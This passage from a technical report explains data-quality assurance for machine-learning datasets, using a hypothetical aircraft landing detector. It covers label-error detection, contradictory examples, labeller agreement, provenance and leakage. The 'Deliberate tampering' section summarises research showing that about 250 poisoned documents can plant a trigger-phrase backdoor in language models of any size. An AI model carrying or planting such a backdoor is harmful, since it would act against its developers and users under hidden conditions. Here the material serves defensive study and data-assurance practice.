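| 4 | Airborne | 0.12 | 0.88 | Yes |
| 5 | Landed | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |
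| 6 | Landed | 0.08 | 0.92 | No |
| 7 | Landed | 0.55 | 0.45 | No |
| 8 | Landed | 0.80 | 0.20 | Yes |

The threshold for Airborne is (0.98 + 0.96 + 0.94 + 0.12) / 4 = 0.75, and the threshold for Landed is (0.95 + 0.92 + 0.45 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.63. Reading 4 is a suspect because its probability of Landed, 0.88, is above 0.63. Its margin is 0.12 − 0.88 = −0.76, so it ranks above reading 8, whose margin is −0.60. Reading 7 has a slightly higher predicted probability of Airborne than of Landed, but 0.55 is below the Airborne threshold of 0.75, so it is not a suspect. Separate thresholds help when a model is overconfident about one class, because a reading then needs a higher probability of that class to become a suspect.

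A reviewer watches the video and finds that the label on reading 4 is wrong, because the reading came after touchdown. The label on reading 8 is right, because the aircraft had landed very smoothly on wet ground, where the altimeter still showed 40 feet.

All readings from one landing must stay in the same part of the split, or the model could learn to repeat a labeller's mistake that affects the whole landing.

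Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method identifies label errors exactly. One condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. For instance, people are more likely to label a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub. The landing labels probably do not meet this condition, since mistakes are more likely near touchdown than in steady flight.

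Confident learning is also poor at finding mistakes that follow a rule. If the developers used braking to decide when Landed begins, the models would learn that rule and their predictions would match the labels. The list of suspected errors could then be empty even though thousands of labels are wrong.

### How many labels are wrong in published datasets?

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used confident learning to find likely label errors in ten widely used image, text and sound datasets. Five online workers reviewed each suspect label that was checked, and the label counted as wrong if fewer than three accepted it. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten datasets. The table gives results for five of them.

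| Dataset | Content | Share of checked suspects that were wrong | Estimated share of all labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 20% | 0.54% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 90% | 1.35% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 75% | 10.12% |

On average, only 51% of the suspect labels were wrong, so deleting every suspect would have removed nearly as many correct labels as wrong ones. In MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two datasets with the fewest errors, at least 80% of the suspect labels were correct. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognised.

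The 3.3% is a minimum because nobody checked the labels that the method had not flagged. But it depends on a broad definition of "wrong". Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels counted as errors, a majority of workers chose the suggested replacement for only 1,428, or 2.9% of all the images in the set. For the rest, a majority saw both labels or neither in the image, or there was no majority.

A more recent audit, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), checked 200 labels from each of two image collections, COCO and Cityscapes. It judged 6 labels certainly wrong in COCO (3%) and 3 in Cityscapes (1.5%). Because the samples are small, the true rates could plausibly be about 1% to 6% for COCO and 0.3% to 4% for Cityscapes, so COCO is not clearly worse. Checking existing labels also misses objects that nobody labelled.

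Label errors can be far more common in datasets built from images that models get wrong. A model may fail because an image is hard or because its label is wrong, so a dataset of failures will also include bad labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 47% of the labels are wrong in one part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images. Developers who gather difficult landings to improve the detector should expect the same effect and check those labels first.

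*Hard or Mislabeled?* also measured how often its human annotator made mistakes. On control images with known answers, the annotator accepted 29% of the wrong labels but never rejected a right one. Auditors can correct for this by dividing the observed error rate by 0.71, the share of wrong labels the annotator caught. If the annotator found 20 wrong labels in 100, the true number would be about 28.

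### Language models as checkers

Language models can be used to check whether a label matches the material it describes. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that when a model's answer differed from the label, the label was more likely to be wrong if the model's confidence was high. Combining several models and prompts also improved error detection.

*SynthAVE* (2026) used language models to check labels for e-commerce products. The models disagreed on 11.1% of the labels, and 66.8% of those were wrong, compared with 2.37% of the rest. Overall, 9.5% of the labels were wrong, and the check caught 78% of these errors (7.4% of all labels). It also flagged about 4% of the correct labels. A single expert then reviewed the disagreements, which reduced the estimated error rate to 2.1%, assuming the expert was always right.

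The two automated judges in *Hard or Mislabeled?* rarely raised false alarms, but they missed many more errors, especially in ImageNet-A, another collection of difficult images. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of information about published studies and asked a language model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong dates. It did not detect that the researchers had swapped two columns and two rows, and it cited page numbers as support for the swapped entries.

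| Check | Errors missed | Correct labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 22% | 4% |
| *Hard or Mislabeled?*, part of ImageNet-Hard | 35% | 0% |
| *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ImageNet-A | 93% | 1% |
| *Expediting data extraction*, planted wrong dates | 90% | – |

The 0% results partly from the calculation, which assumes that the annotator was wrong whenever the judges flagged a label the annotator had accepted. The result for wrong dates is also old by the standards of language models, which have improved greatly since 2025. But the same judges caught 65% of the errors in one collection and 7% in another, so a checker's performance on one dataset is a poor guide to its performance on the next. A checker that misses most errors can still save reviewers time, but its failure to flag a label is not evidence that the label is right.

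A team can easily test a checker on its own data by planting errors there. The planted errors need to resemble real ones. A checker would easily detect the label "Landed" at 300 feet, but it might miss a touchdown marked half a second early, a mistake a tired labeller is more likely to make.

### Rare cases that look like errors

In the 2021 audit, confident learning flagged a photograph of a runway seen from the cockpit, labelled as an aeroplane, and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine. Both labels were right, but the pictures were unusual for their classes. A model may confidently disagree with a label because the label is wrong or because the model has seen few similar examples, and its probabilities alone are not enough to tell which.

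Reading 8, from the smooth landing on wet ground, is a case of this kind. Suppose 24 of the 1,200 recorded landings are like it, and the team deletes every suspect, including 18 of these. Losing those 18 shrinks the dataset by only 1.5%, but it removes three-quarters of the examples of a case that is already difficult for the network.

Deleting suspected label errors from the test data would hide the network's failures. If 5 of the network's 9 errors on the 300 test landings were smooth landings on wet ground, and the team deleted those 5, the measured error would fall from 3% to 1.4% (4 in 295), even though the detector would be no better at recognising a landing.

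Sending suspected label errors back to a person is safer. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes data pipelines for self-driving cars that return these suspected errors for relabelling, then retrain the model on the updated data. But if reviewers tend to accept the model's suggestions, each round could replace more of the correct labels on rare cases. The workers in the 2021 audit saw the suggested label alongside the original, whereas the annotator in *Hard or Mislabeled?* worked blind. Blind review is better here because the reviewer's judgement is supposed to be independent of the model's.

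Banks and Ashmore also call for examining outliers closely. A reviewer should watch the video of each suspect landing and record the reason for correcting the label, keeping it, or removing a damaged recording. Reading 8 should stay, and the team should record more landings like it.

To estimate how many errors remain, the reviewer should also check a random sample of unflagged landings. A reviewer who finds no errors in 300 can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the unflagged landings are mislabeled. If the reviewer overlooks 29% of wrong labels, as the annotator in *Hard or Mislabeled?* did, the limit rises to about 1.4%.

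## What if examples in the dataset contradict one another?

Two examples contradict each other when their inputs are nearly the same but their labels differ. Banks and Ashmore expect this in the landing detector's data, because a very smooth landing on a wet strip can produce readings similar to those in flight, although its correct label is Landing. When labelled correctly, such examples cannot satisfy self-consistency (D6), which requires similar cases to have similar labels.

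Contradictions have three different causes, and each needs its own remedy:

- **A labelling mistake.** Somebody marked the wrong moment. The team corrects the label.
- **An unclear rule.** The aircraft touches, bounces and settles. One careful labeller starts Landing at the first contact and another at the last. The team has to settle the rule and relabel.
- **Missing information.** Both labels are right, but the four sensor readings don't contain enough to tell the cases apart. Relabelling cannot help.

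Some contradictions appear when people label the same items more than once. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of an item's difficulty, a labeller's lasting habits and momentary slips. It uses 500 language items, for which four people judged whether one sentence follows from another and then reviewed the labels two months later. Differences between items mattered most, but labellers and rounds of labelling also had an effect. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a label that departed from the consensus. For a typical item, this raises the probability of such a label from roughly 6% to 35%. Part of that increase results from the method, because the researchers used the pattern of labels to identify ambiguous items.

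The landing team could do the same with its videos. A labeller who makes an occasional mistake will disagree with their own earlier label, while one who habitually marks touchdown late will repeat the error. Neither check would reveal information missing from the network's inputs, because the labellers work from video that the network doesn't receive.

### Searching for near-identical examples

Banks and Ashmore suggest looking for examples that share a label but have very different inputs. This would find the smooth wet landing, which resembles no other landing, but also harmless variety, such as the difference between sand and gravel. It is more direct to look for nearly identical inputs with different labels.

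Exact copies are easy to find with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026) hashed 5,318 photographs of the back of the eye from a public collection. They found 464 groups of identical photographs filed under more than one diagnosis, totalling 942 images, or 18% of the collection. In 332 of the groups, the conflict involved glaucoma, myopia and healthy eyes. They had no reference to show which diagnosis was right, so they removed every image in these groups. Some conflicts may come from the labelling scheme, which gives each file only one diagnosis even though a short-sighted person can also have glaucoma.

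Conflicting labels between training and test data also distort the test, because a model is marked wrong for repeating the label it learned. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) reports an audit of underwater photographs that found 23 clusters of duplicates or near-duplicates with more than one label, including five pairs split between training and test data.

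Conflicts can also come from the way a team collects its data. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) found identical pieces of code labelled both vulnerable and non-vulnerable. The main source of these conflicts was the non-vulnerable class, which contained whatever nobody had labelled as vulnerable, including code with undiscovered flaws. The landing detector would have a similar problem if In_Air were the label for every moment that nobody had marked as something else.

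Sensor readings are seldom identical, so the landing team would have to decide how close two readings must be to count as a match. It might match readings that differ by less than 1 foot, 1 knot and 0.02 g, which is about as much as sensor noise could explain. (These and the other landing-detector figures in this section are invented.) For each matching pair with different labels, a reviewer watches both videos. If one label is wrong, the reviewer corrects it. If the labeling rule doesn't settle the case, the team needs to revise the rule. If both labels are right, the inputs lack the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

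### The error that no classifier can avoid

Suppose 100 readings are indistinguishable, but 60 are In_Air and 40 are Landing. A classifier that always answers In_Air makes 40 errors, one that always answers Landing makes 60, and one that guesses at random in the same 60:40 proportions makes 48 on average. No classifier that uses only these inputs can average fewer than 40 errors.

The lowest possible error rate for a given set of inputs is the Bayes error, also called irreducible error. For two classes, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, give it as

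lowest error = average over all inputs x of min(p(x), 1 − p(x))

where p(x) is the probability that an input x belongs to the first class. If the ambiguous pattern makes up 2% of all readings and the network can separate the rest perfectly, the lowest error is 2% × 40% = 0.8%. A requirement of 0.5% would then be impossible to meet, however good the network.

More data of the same kind would not help. With 10,000 readings of this pattern, about 6,000 would be In_Air and 4,000 Landing, and the best answer would still be wrong 40% of the time. Such contradictions are one reason the error on a learning curve levels off above zero.

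Banks and Ashmore propose redesigning the system with more sensor inputs. Suppose the aircraft had a sensor for wheel rotation. Among the 60 In_Air readings, the wheels are stationary in 57 and turning in 3, just after a bounce. Among the 40 Landing readings, they are turning in 36 and sliding without turning in 4. The best classifier would then make 7 errors instead of 40. Readings from the previous few seconds would also add information, without new hardware.

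The developers could also change the requirement. If the detector had five seconds after touchdown to report a landing, the aircraft would have time to slow down and roll over some bumps, and its readings would no longer resemble flight. Alternatively, the developers could have the detector always answer In_Air for the ambiguous pattern. It would still make 40 errors in 100, but they would all be late reports of a landing rather than false ones.

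To estimate irreducible error, a team can have several people label each item and use the share who choose a class as an estimate of p(x). With few labellers, the resulting error estimate is too low on average. For an item with a true 60:40 split, the irreducible error is 40%, but a single labeller always gives an estimate of 0% because one label cannot show disagreement, and three labellers give 24% on average. Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimate improves faster with more labellers than earlier theory suggested. For a two-class version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, with about 50 labels per image, they show that the estimate is at most 0.3 percentage points too low on average.

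That guarantee assumes that the labellers have the same information as the model. For CIFAR-10, the original labels in effect described full-sized photographs, whereas the people who supplied the 50 labels saw shrunken ones and were less certain. The estimated limit was higher than the 0.05% error rate of an existing model, which would be impossible if the estimate were right. For the landing detector, the estimate would instead be too low. Labellers watching video would all agree that the smooth wet landing was a landing, so the estimated limit would be close to zero. The search for near-identical readings is a better guide here because it uses the same four numbers as the network.

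### Measuring agreement between labellers

Agreement between labellers, usually called inter-annotator agreement, is mainly a test of the labelling rule. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two people agree. Suppose two people label the same 100 moments as In_Air or Landing:

| | Second labeller: In_Air | Second labeller: Landing |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: In_Air | 85 | 5 |
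| First labeller: Landing | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 moments, which sounds good. But each of them chose In_Air 90% of the time, so they would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains, it compares the observed agreement Pₒ with the agreement Pₑ expected by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

By chance, both would choose In_Air 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and Landing 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so Pₑ is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

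Kappa is sometimes misread as a percentage of agreement. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) describes its own kappa of 0.8 as 80% agreement. With the proportions above, a kappa of 0.8 would require about 96% agreement.

Kappa can also be low despite nearly perfect agreement when one class is very common. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, yet kappa was 0.00. This happens when one rater gives every item the same score and the other gives a different score once. Some researchers prefer measures with a different baseline for chance agreement, such as PABAK, which fixes it at 50%, or Gwet's AC1. The table shows kappa, PABAK and AC1 for the landing labels, calculated with the formulas in Menzner and Leidner (2026), *Multi-Label Agreement*.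 The last column is for two people who never watch the video and choose In_Air at random 90% of the time.

| Measure | Assumed chance agreement | Score for the two labellers | Score for random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 82% | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| PABAK | 50% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| AC1 | 18% | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Menzner and Leidner regard these as measures of different things and warn against choosing whichever gives the most favourable result. The last column is a strong argument for using kappa in a safety case, because an AC1 of 0.78 would look respectable even though the labels contain no information about the landing.

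Any single measure of agreement leaves out a good deal. The two labellers agreed on only 5 of the 15 moments that either of them called Landing, the class that matters. The sample is also small, so even if the 100 moments were independent, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.73. James also points out that agreement shows consistency, not correctness. Two people who both start Landed when the pilot brakes would have a kappa of 1, but their labels would be wrong.

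For landings, comparing the times at which the two people mark touchdown would be more informative. A steady half-second gap suggests that they read the rule differently, while large gaps on a few landings suggest difficult cases or mistakes.

### Writing rules for labellers

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice* (RE means requirements engineering), interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations about labelling requirements for self-driving cars. The interviewees described five problems: rare cases, ambiguity, changing requirements, inconsistent requirements and a lack of resources. One doubted that unambiguous rules were possible, because "images are inherently ambiguous". Others said that some rules hadn't been written, such as whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian.

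Labelling guidelines in this industry often exceed 140 pages, and adding more detail doesn't necessarily help. One interviewee said that guidelines could not be concise and also cover every case. Rules changed in the middle of projects, and one participant wanted version numbers to show which rules each batch had followed. Another said that labellers did not always know why they were labelling something. Tight budgets made these problems worse. One team cut its manual checks from 10% of labels to 5%, and an interviewee estimated that repairing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly from the start.

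The interviewees recommend testing rules on a small batch, revising them with the labellers and recording each version. This is sensible advice, but the evidence that poor rules harm the finished system is the interviewees' professional opinion, because the researchers did not measure any labels or models. The labelling-error study that misinterprets kappa lists the same participants in the same roles, so it is not independent confirmation.

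Several of the same researchers then designed a format for such rules. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, propose two documents. The developers and the labelling company first agree on an Annotation Negotiation Card, which covers the purpose of the system, the operating conditions, legal limits, tools and class definitions, quality checks, and control of changes. They then write individual rules in a fixed form: when something occurs, in a given context, the labeller shall take a given action, sometimes within a stated limit. Each rule has a reason, a test and a link back to the Card. These samples come from an emergency-braking system for city streets:

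| When | The labeller shall | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian is partly hidden | Draw a box around the full estimated body, including the feet | The system needs the whole body to predict a path |
| A person is in a wheelchair | Add the label "wheelchair" | The person counts as a rider but moves more slowly than other riders |
| An object appears only as a reflection | Ignore it | Reflections cause false braking |
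| An image is too blurry to show the class | Flag it | Unidentifiable objects add noise |

The landing detector's two-second rule for Landed could take the same form and cover bounces: "When the aircraft leaves the ground again after first contact, on any surface, the labeller shall keep the label Landing until both main wheels have stayed down for two seconds." The reason is that the detector must never report Landed while the aircraft is in the air. The test might be that two people place the start of Landed within half a second of each other in 95 of 100 landings.

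Peng and colleagues checked DARS against the 18 types of labelling error from the earlier interviews, which have 44 root causes. The Card addressed 29 of the causes and the individual rules addressed 18, with some overlap. Every type of error had at least one cause covered, but nothing in DARS prevents fatigue, for example. They conclude that many errors start before labelling begins, with poor agreement on the task. However, they matched DARS to the causes themselves, as a paper exercise, and have not yet tried it in a real labelling project.

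The samples also show how hard it is to remove ambiguity. "Pedestrian" covers people on foot, including those standing, and "rider" covers people on a bicycle, so a cyclist waiting at a light with one foot on the ground could fit either label. The labeller is meant to flag an unblurred face for review in one place but blur it in another. A fixed format makes such conflicts easier to spot, which may be its main benefit.

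### Should a dataset keep disagreement?

Many engineers treat disagreement as noise. Saeeda and colleagues include it in their list of 18 errors, and one of their interviewees called consensus "essential". The usual remedy is a majority vote or adjudication, in which a more experienced person reviews the disputed items and decides. The dataset then has one label per item, and an assessor can check it against the rule.

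Other researchers argue that this throws information away. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes errors, such as a misread instruction, from real differences in judgement. It cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between answers from language models. The labellers disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) recommends training on the spread of labels. If three of five people choose In_Air and two choose Landing, the label becomes 60% In_Air and 40% Landing, called a soft label.

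Experiments with soft labels have had mixed results, all of them on language tasks:

- In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a model trained on soft labels found 70.6% of the most disputed kind of argument, compared with 60.8% for one trained on majority votes. The training objective changed as well, so the soft labels may not deserve all the credit.
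- In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), single labels gave the best classification score when all the labellers were included, but soft labels matched the labellers' uncertainty better.
- In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which concerns sexism in Arabic comments, soft labels improved the match with labellers on contested comments and worsened it on unanimous ones.

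The choice depends on whether the question has one right answer. Reasonable people can differ over whether a comment is sexist, and a majority vote hides that disagreement. But whether an aircraft's wheels are on the ground is a matter of fact, so if two people label a video differently, at least one has made a mistake or the rule is unclear. The landing team should adjudicate these disagreements. It should also keep each person's original label, which takes almost no effort and helps the team find where the rule is failing.

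Adjudication should not remove contradictions that come from missing information. If the team deleted the 40 Landing readings that look like flight, or relabelled them In_Air, the network would learn to predict In_Air with certainty for such readings. If the correct labels are left in, the usual classification loss is lowest when the network gives In_Air a probability of 60%. The aircraft's software could treat that as undecided and wait for more readings.

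## Can the source and handling of the data be relied on?

Checks on labels, coverage and agreement all take for granted that the numbers in the dataset are the ones the sensors produced, and that they still describe the aircraft and the strips. Banks and Ashmore treated this as a "meta-consideration", outside their nine criteria. A team can break the reliability of data into four questions:

- Would the same measurement, made again, give the same value?
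- Does the team know where each record came from?
- Has anyone or anything changed the data without leaving a record?
- Do the data still describe the world in which the system will work?

Reliable data can still be incorrect. If an altimeter reads 40 feet after every touchdown on wet ground, its readings are repeatable, their source is known and nobody has altered them, but they are wrong. A height copied from an anonymous spreadsheet may happen to be right, but the team has no reason to trust it.

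The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) lists 24 properties that safety-related data may need. The club (SCSC) is a professional network for people who build, study and regulate such systems. Its list includes traceability (a link back to the source), history (an audit trail of changes), timeliness and lifetime, but not repeatability. It also includes integrity, defined as data being "correct, true and unaltered". These qualities need different checks. A computer can confirm that a file is unaltered, but somebody has to check it against the aircraft, the strip or the video to find out whether it is true.

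### Repeating a measurement

Suppose the team puts two altimeters on a stand exactly 10 feet above the ground and takes five readings from each. (All the landing-detector figures in this section are invented.)

| Altimeter | Readings in feet | Average error | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 12, 9, 11, 10 | 0 | 1.6 feet |
| B | 12.0, 12.1, 11.9, 12.0, 12.0 | 2.0 feet too high | 0.07 feet |

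Altimeter B's error is easier to correct because it is repeatable. The team can subtract 2 feet from its readings, provided each record includes the instrument's serial number and somebody kept the calibration result. No correction can remove the scatter from a single reading by altimeter A.

Pilots cannot fly exactly the same landing twice, so differences between the readings from two landings reflect both the sensor's scatter and real differences in the flight. Carrying two altimeters avoids this problem because both measure the same landing. But two of the same type would probably both misread over wet ground, and their agreement would hide the error. The 2025 edition of the SCSC guidance recommends checking data against real-world physical measurements, which would reveal the error.

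Calibration also has to be repeated because sensors degrade with age. Suppose an altimeter read correctly in March but 3 feet too high in September, and the pilots made 200 landings in between. If the error grew steadily, the team could correct each landing by its date. If a hard landing in June caused the whole error, the same correction would add error to accurate spring readings and leave some in the summer readings. The team couldn't tell which happened from only two checks. With monthly checks, only about 33 landings would be in doubt.

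### One landing from sensor to training set

The record of a single landing, such as landing 417 on wet gravel, goes through several stages of handling before the network is trained on it, and each stage needs its own control.

| Stage | What could go wrong | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The altimeter measures height | It has read 3 feet high since a hard landing | Calibration before and after the flight |
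| An engineer copies the file from the aircraft | The copy loses its last ten seconds | A hash calculated before and after copying |
| A script converts metres to feet | A new version rounds to the nearest 10 feet | A lineage record, and a rerun with the old version |
| A labeller marks touchdown | Somebody later moves the mark by a second | Version control, with the name and date of each change |
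| The generative tool makes 50 variations | Nobody knows which recording they imitate | The number 417 attached to every variation |
| The team assembles the training set | It picks up an old copy with a wrong label | A list of the approved files and their hashes |

A cryptographic hash is a code calculated from a file. It is designed so that changing even one digit of the file changes the code, and so that nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same code. If the codes match after copying, the copy is exact. A match shows nothing about what happened before the hash was first calculated, so the aircraft's recorder should calculate it as soon as the flight ends. Anyone who can change both the file and the stored hash can hide the change, so the team should keep the hashes where people who edit the data cannot reach them, or add a digital signature, which ties a hash to the holder of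 a secret key.

Much of the handling changes data on purpose. Converting metres to feet produces a new file with a new hash, whether the conversion is right or wrong. A lineage record therefore lists the hash of the input, the version and settings of the script, and the hash of the output, so that anyone can rerun the step and check whether the result is the same. The generative tool presumably uses random numbers, so its record also needs the random seed.

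SCSC warns that filtering and combining data can lose information about where they came from. One of its case histories describes a freight train that derailed in San Bernardino, California, in 1989. Nobody had entered the actual weights, so the company's computer used estimates. These were too low, and the braking was insufficient for the descent. A total calculated from estimates looks the same as one calculated from measurements. The landing detector's schema allows up to 2% of heights to be missing, and a script might fill these gaps with values halfway between their neighbours. The script should mark each height it fills in.

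Version control names each version of the dataset and records which version each model was trained on. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a shift towards treating data as safety-critical in the same way as software code, which engineers have long kept under version control. If a reviewer finds a wrong label on landing 417, the team can look up every model trained with that label.

None of these controls covers records that never entered the dataset. Suppose the engineers discarded 60 recordings in which the pilot abandoned the approach. Every remaining file would match its hash and have a complete lineage, but the network would have no examples of an aircraft descending almost to the strip and climbing away. SCSC mentions a similar fault, keeping only the test runs that succeeded. The team therefore needs to document the dataset's purpose, what they left out and why, which version of the labelling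 rules applied, and any known gaps.

### How much control is enough?

Unlike Banks and Ashmore, SCSC grades its recommendations by four assurance levels, which depend on how severe an accident could be and how likely a data error is to contribute to one. It highly recommends configuration management, the formal control of changes, at every level. It highly recommends hashes, digital signatures and supply-chain tracing at the top two levels, recommends them at the next, and makes no recommendation on them at the lowest.

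SCSC judges likelihood by how directly an error could lead to an accident, how far the system depends on the data, and how easily people could prevent, detect or correct the error. It uses the lowest of these three ratings, so one good safeguard can lower the overall rating. SCSC acknowledges that this may seem counterintuitive, and allows it only if the safeguard is in place and applies to the error being rated. The team should therefore rate each kind of error separately. For example, hashes would justify a low rating for altered files, but not for incorrect readings from a drifting altimeter.

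The 2025 tables don't fit training data well. They sort the detailed controls by five kinds of data, and training data isn't one of them, though SCSC recognises it as a separate category elsewhere. The entry for hashes applies only to data that a system processes in operation. The machine-learning appendix calls for configuration management and formal change control but doesn't grade them. SCSC encourages users to extend the tables, so the landing-detector team could adopt the same grades for its recordings, but it would have to justify that choice itself.

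### Deliberate tampering

Poisoning means deliberately putting harmful examples into training data so that the model learns something its developers did not intend. In one form, called a backdoor, the model behaves normally except under a particular condition. The 2026 guidance lists poisoning as a risk even for carefully selected datasets and requires developers to analyse unintended behaviour that malicious data could cause.

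In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tested, even though the largest models had over 20 times as much clean training data as the smallest. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase, and it did not work with only 100 poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Earlier research on training language models from scratch had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, which would make very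 large datasets hard to poison.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an already trained model. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly.

This is a serious problem for tolerances set as a percentage. The largest training set would contain about 155 million documents if each were as long as the poisoned ones. A limit of 0.1% faulty documents would then allow 155,000, over 600 times the 250 that sufficed. Random sampling would not help much either, since a reviewer would have to read about 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250.

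A percentage limit is still reasonable for accidental, scattered errors, because correct examples tend to outweigh them. For deliberate errors, it makes more sense to restrict where records come from, with a rule such as "no record enters the training set unless two people have matched it to a flight". The figure of 250 should not become a new tolerance, because it was found for one simple effect in language models, and 250 recordings would be more than a fifth of the landing detector's 1,200.

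Provenance controls can rule out some kinds of tampering. If the aircraft's recorder signs each file, nobody without the key can alter or replace a recording unnoticed. But a signature does not protect against an authorised person who adds a harmful record, or against data that were already harmful when they arrived. Souly and colleagues note that developers often obtain fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though how feasible this is has been less well studied.

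Statistical checks and label reviews can find records that look unusual, but a harmful record may look ordinary. Testing the finished model can miss a backdoor if the tests never include the condition that activates it. A clean result therefore makes tampering less likely but cannot rule it out.

The landing detector is easier to protect than a language model trained on the public web, because each recording should match a flight log and a video. The generative tool is more vulnerable, particularly if its supplier trained it on data the team cannot inspect.

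### Keeping training and test data independent

The team also needs to know where records came from so that it can keep its test fair. Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the training data, which can let the model score well by memorizing. SCSC's machine-learning appendix advises against drawing training data and independent verification data from any common source, including shared environments, simulators, tools and mathematical models.

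*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured how sharing an environment between training and test data affects online mapping, where a car works out the lane markings, road edges and crossings around it from its own sensors, without a stored map. It found that in two widely used driving datasets, many test examples came from almost the same spot as a training example.

| Dataset | Area covered | Test examples within 5 metres of a training example | After dividing the data by location |
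|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | About 5 km² in Boston and Singapore | 85.5% | 1.1% |
| Argoverse 2 | About 17 km² in six US cities | 41.9% | 0.0% |

The creators of both datasets divided them by time, so that no drive was split between training and testing. That was sensible for their main purpose, detecting and predicting the movement of vehicles, because other cars move between one drive and the next. But roads stay in place, so a model tested on a road it had seen in training could recognise a building or a traffic sign and reproduce the map that went with it.

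When the researchers trained and tested existing methods with no overlap between the training and test areas, some lost more than 45 points of mean average precision, a score out of 100. Some design choices also helped less than they had appeared to, so the overlap had led engineers to misjudge both how to build these systems and how well they worked.

The dataset comes with two kinds of split. One separates neighbourhoods within the same cities, and the other reserves whole cities for testing, which is harder. The right choice depends on the claim being made. A driving system for cars sold only in Boston could reasonably be trained and tested on different Boston streets, but its score would be poor evidence of how it would perform in Miami.

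Suppose the 1,200 landings took place on 40 strips, with 30 on each. If the developers picked 300 test landings at random, almost all would be on strips that also appeared in training, and the network might have learned those strips' bumps. Holding back ten whole strips also gives 300 test landings, but on strips that were not used in training. The drawback is that this test provides less independent evidence, because landings on the same strip resemble one another, and ten strips are a small sample of the places where the aircraft might land.

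The generated landings could undo this separation between training and test data. If the developers give the tool all 1,200 recordings, it may produce near-copies of test landings, which then go into the training set. They should divide the recordings first and give the tool only those in the training set. An assessor can confirm this afterwards if every generated landing is labelled with the numbers of the recordings used to produce it.

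### When data go out of date

Landing data recorded in 2023 can stop representing current landings, even though it is still an accurate record of the earlier ones. SCSC attributes this ageing to changes outside a system and to gradual changes within it, such as a valve that responds more slowly. The landing strip might be resurfaced, or the aircraft might carry a heavier load and settle differently on its wheels. Hashes cannot detect these changes, because an outdated file still matches its hash.

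The 2026 guidance adds a principle that developers must maintain safety assurance through every change, reuse and new purpose, with a process for detecting and reviewing changes. This applies to the landing detector from the start because its developers are reusing recordings from a light aircraft. *JARVIS D 5.4 Whitepaper on Dataset Creation* (2026), from a European programme that developed digital assistants for aviation, also treats long-term maintenance as part of a dataset's life.

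SCSC recommends recording when data expire and how often to recheck them. A fixed expiry date is simple but crude, because a change of undercarriage could make recordings obsolete the next day. The team could review the dataset every year and after any change to the aircraft, its sensors or the planned strips.

A yearly trial of 30 new landings would catch only large changes, because even a trial with no errors would show only that the failure rate was below about 10%, with 95% confidence. Comparing the sensor readings with the old recordings might reveal a smaller change sooner, such as a consistently softer jolt at touchdown. The team should mark expired recordings as retired but keep them, because accident investigators may need the exact data behind a model still in use.

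## Does the data prepare the system for faults and unusual conditions?

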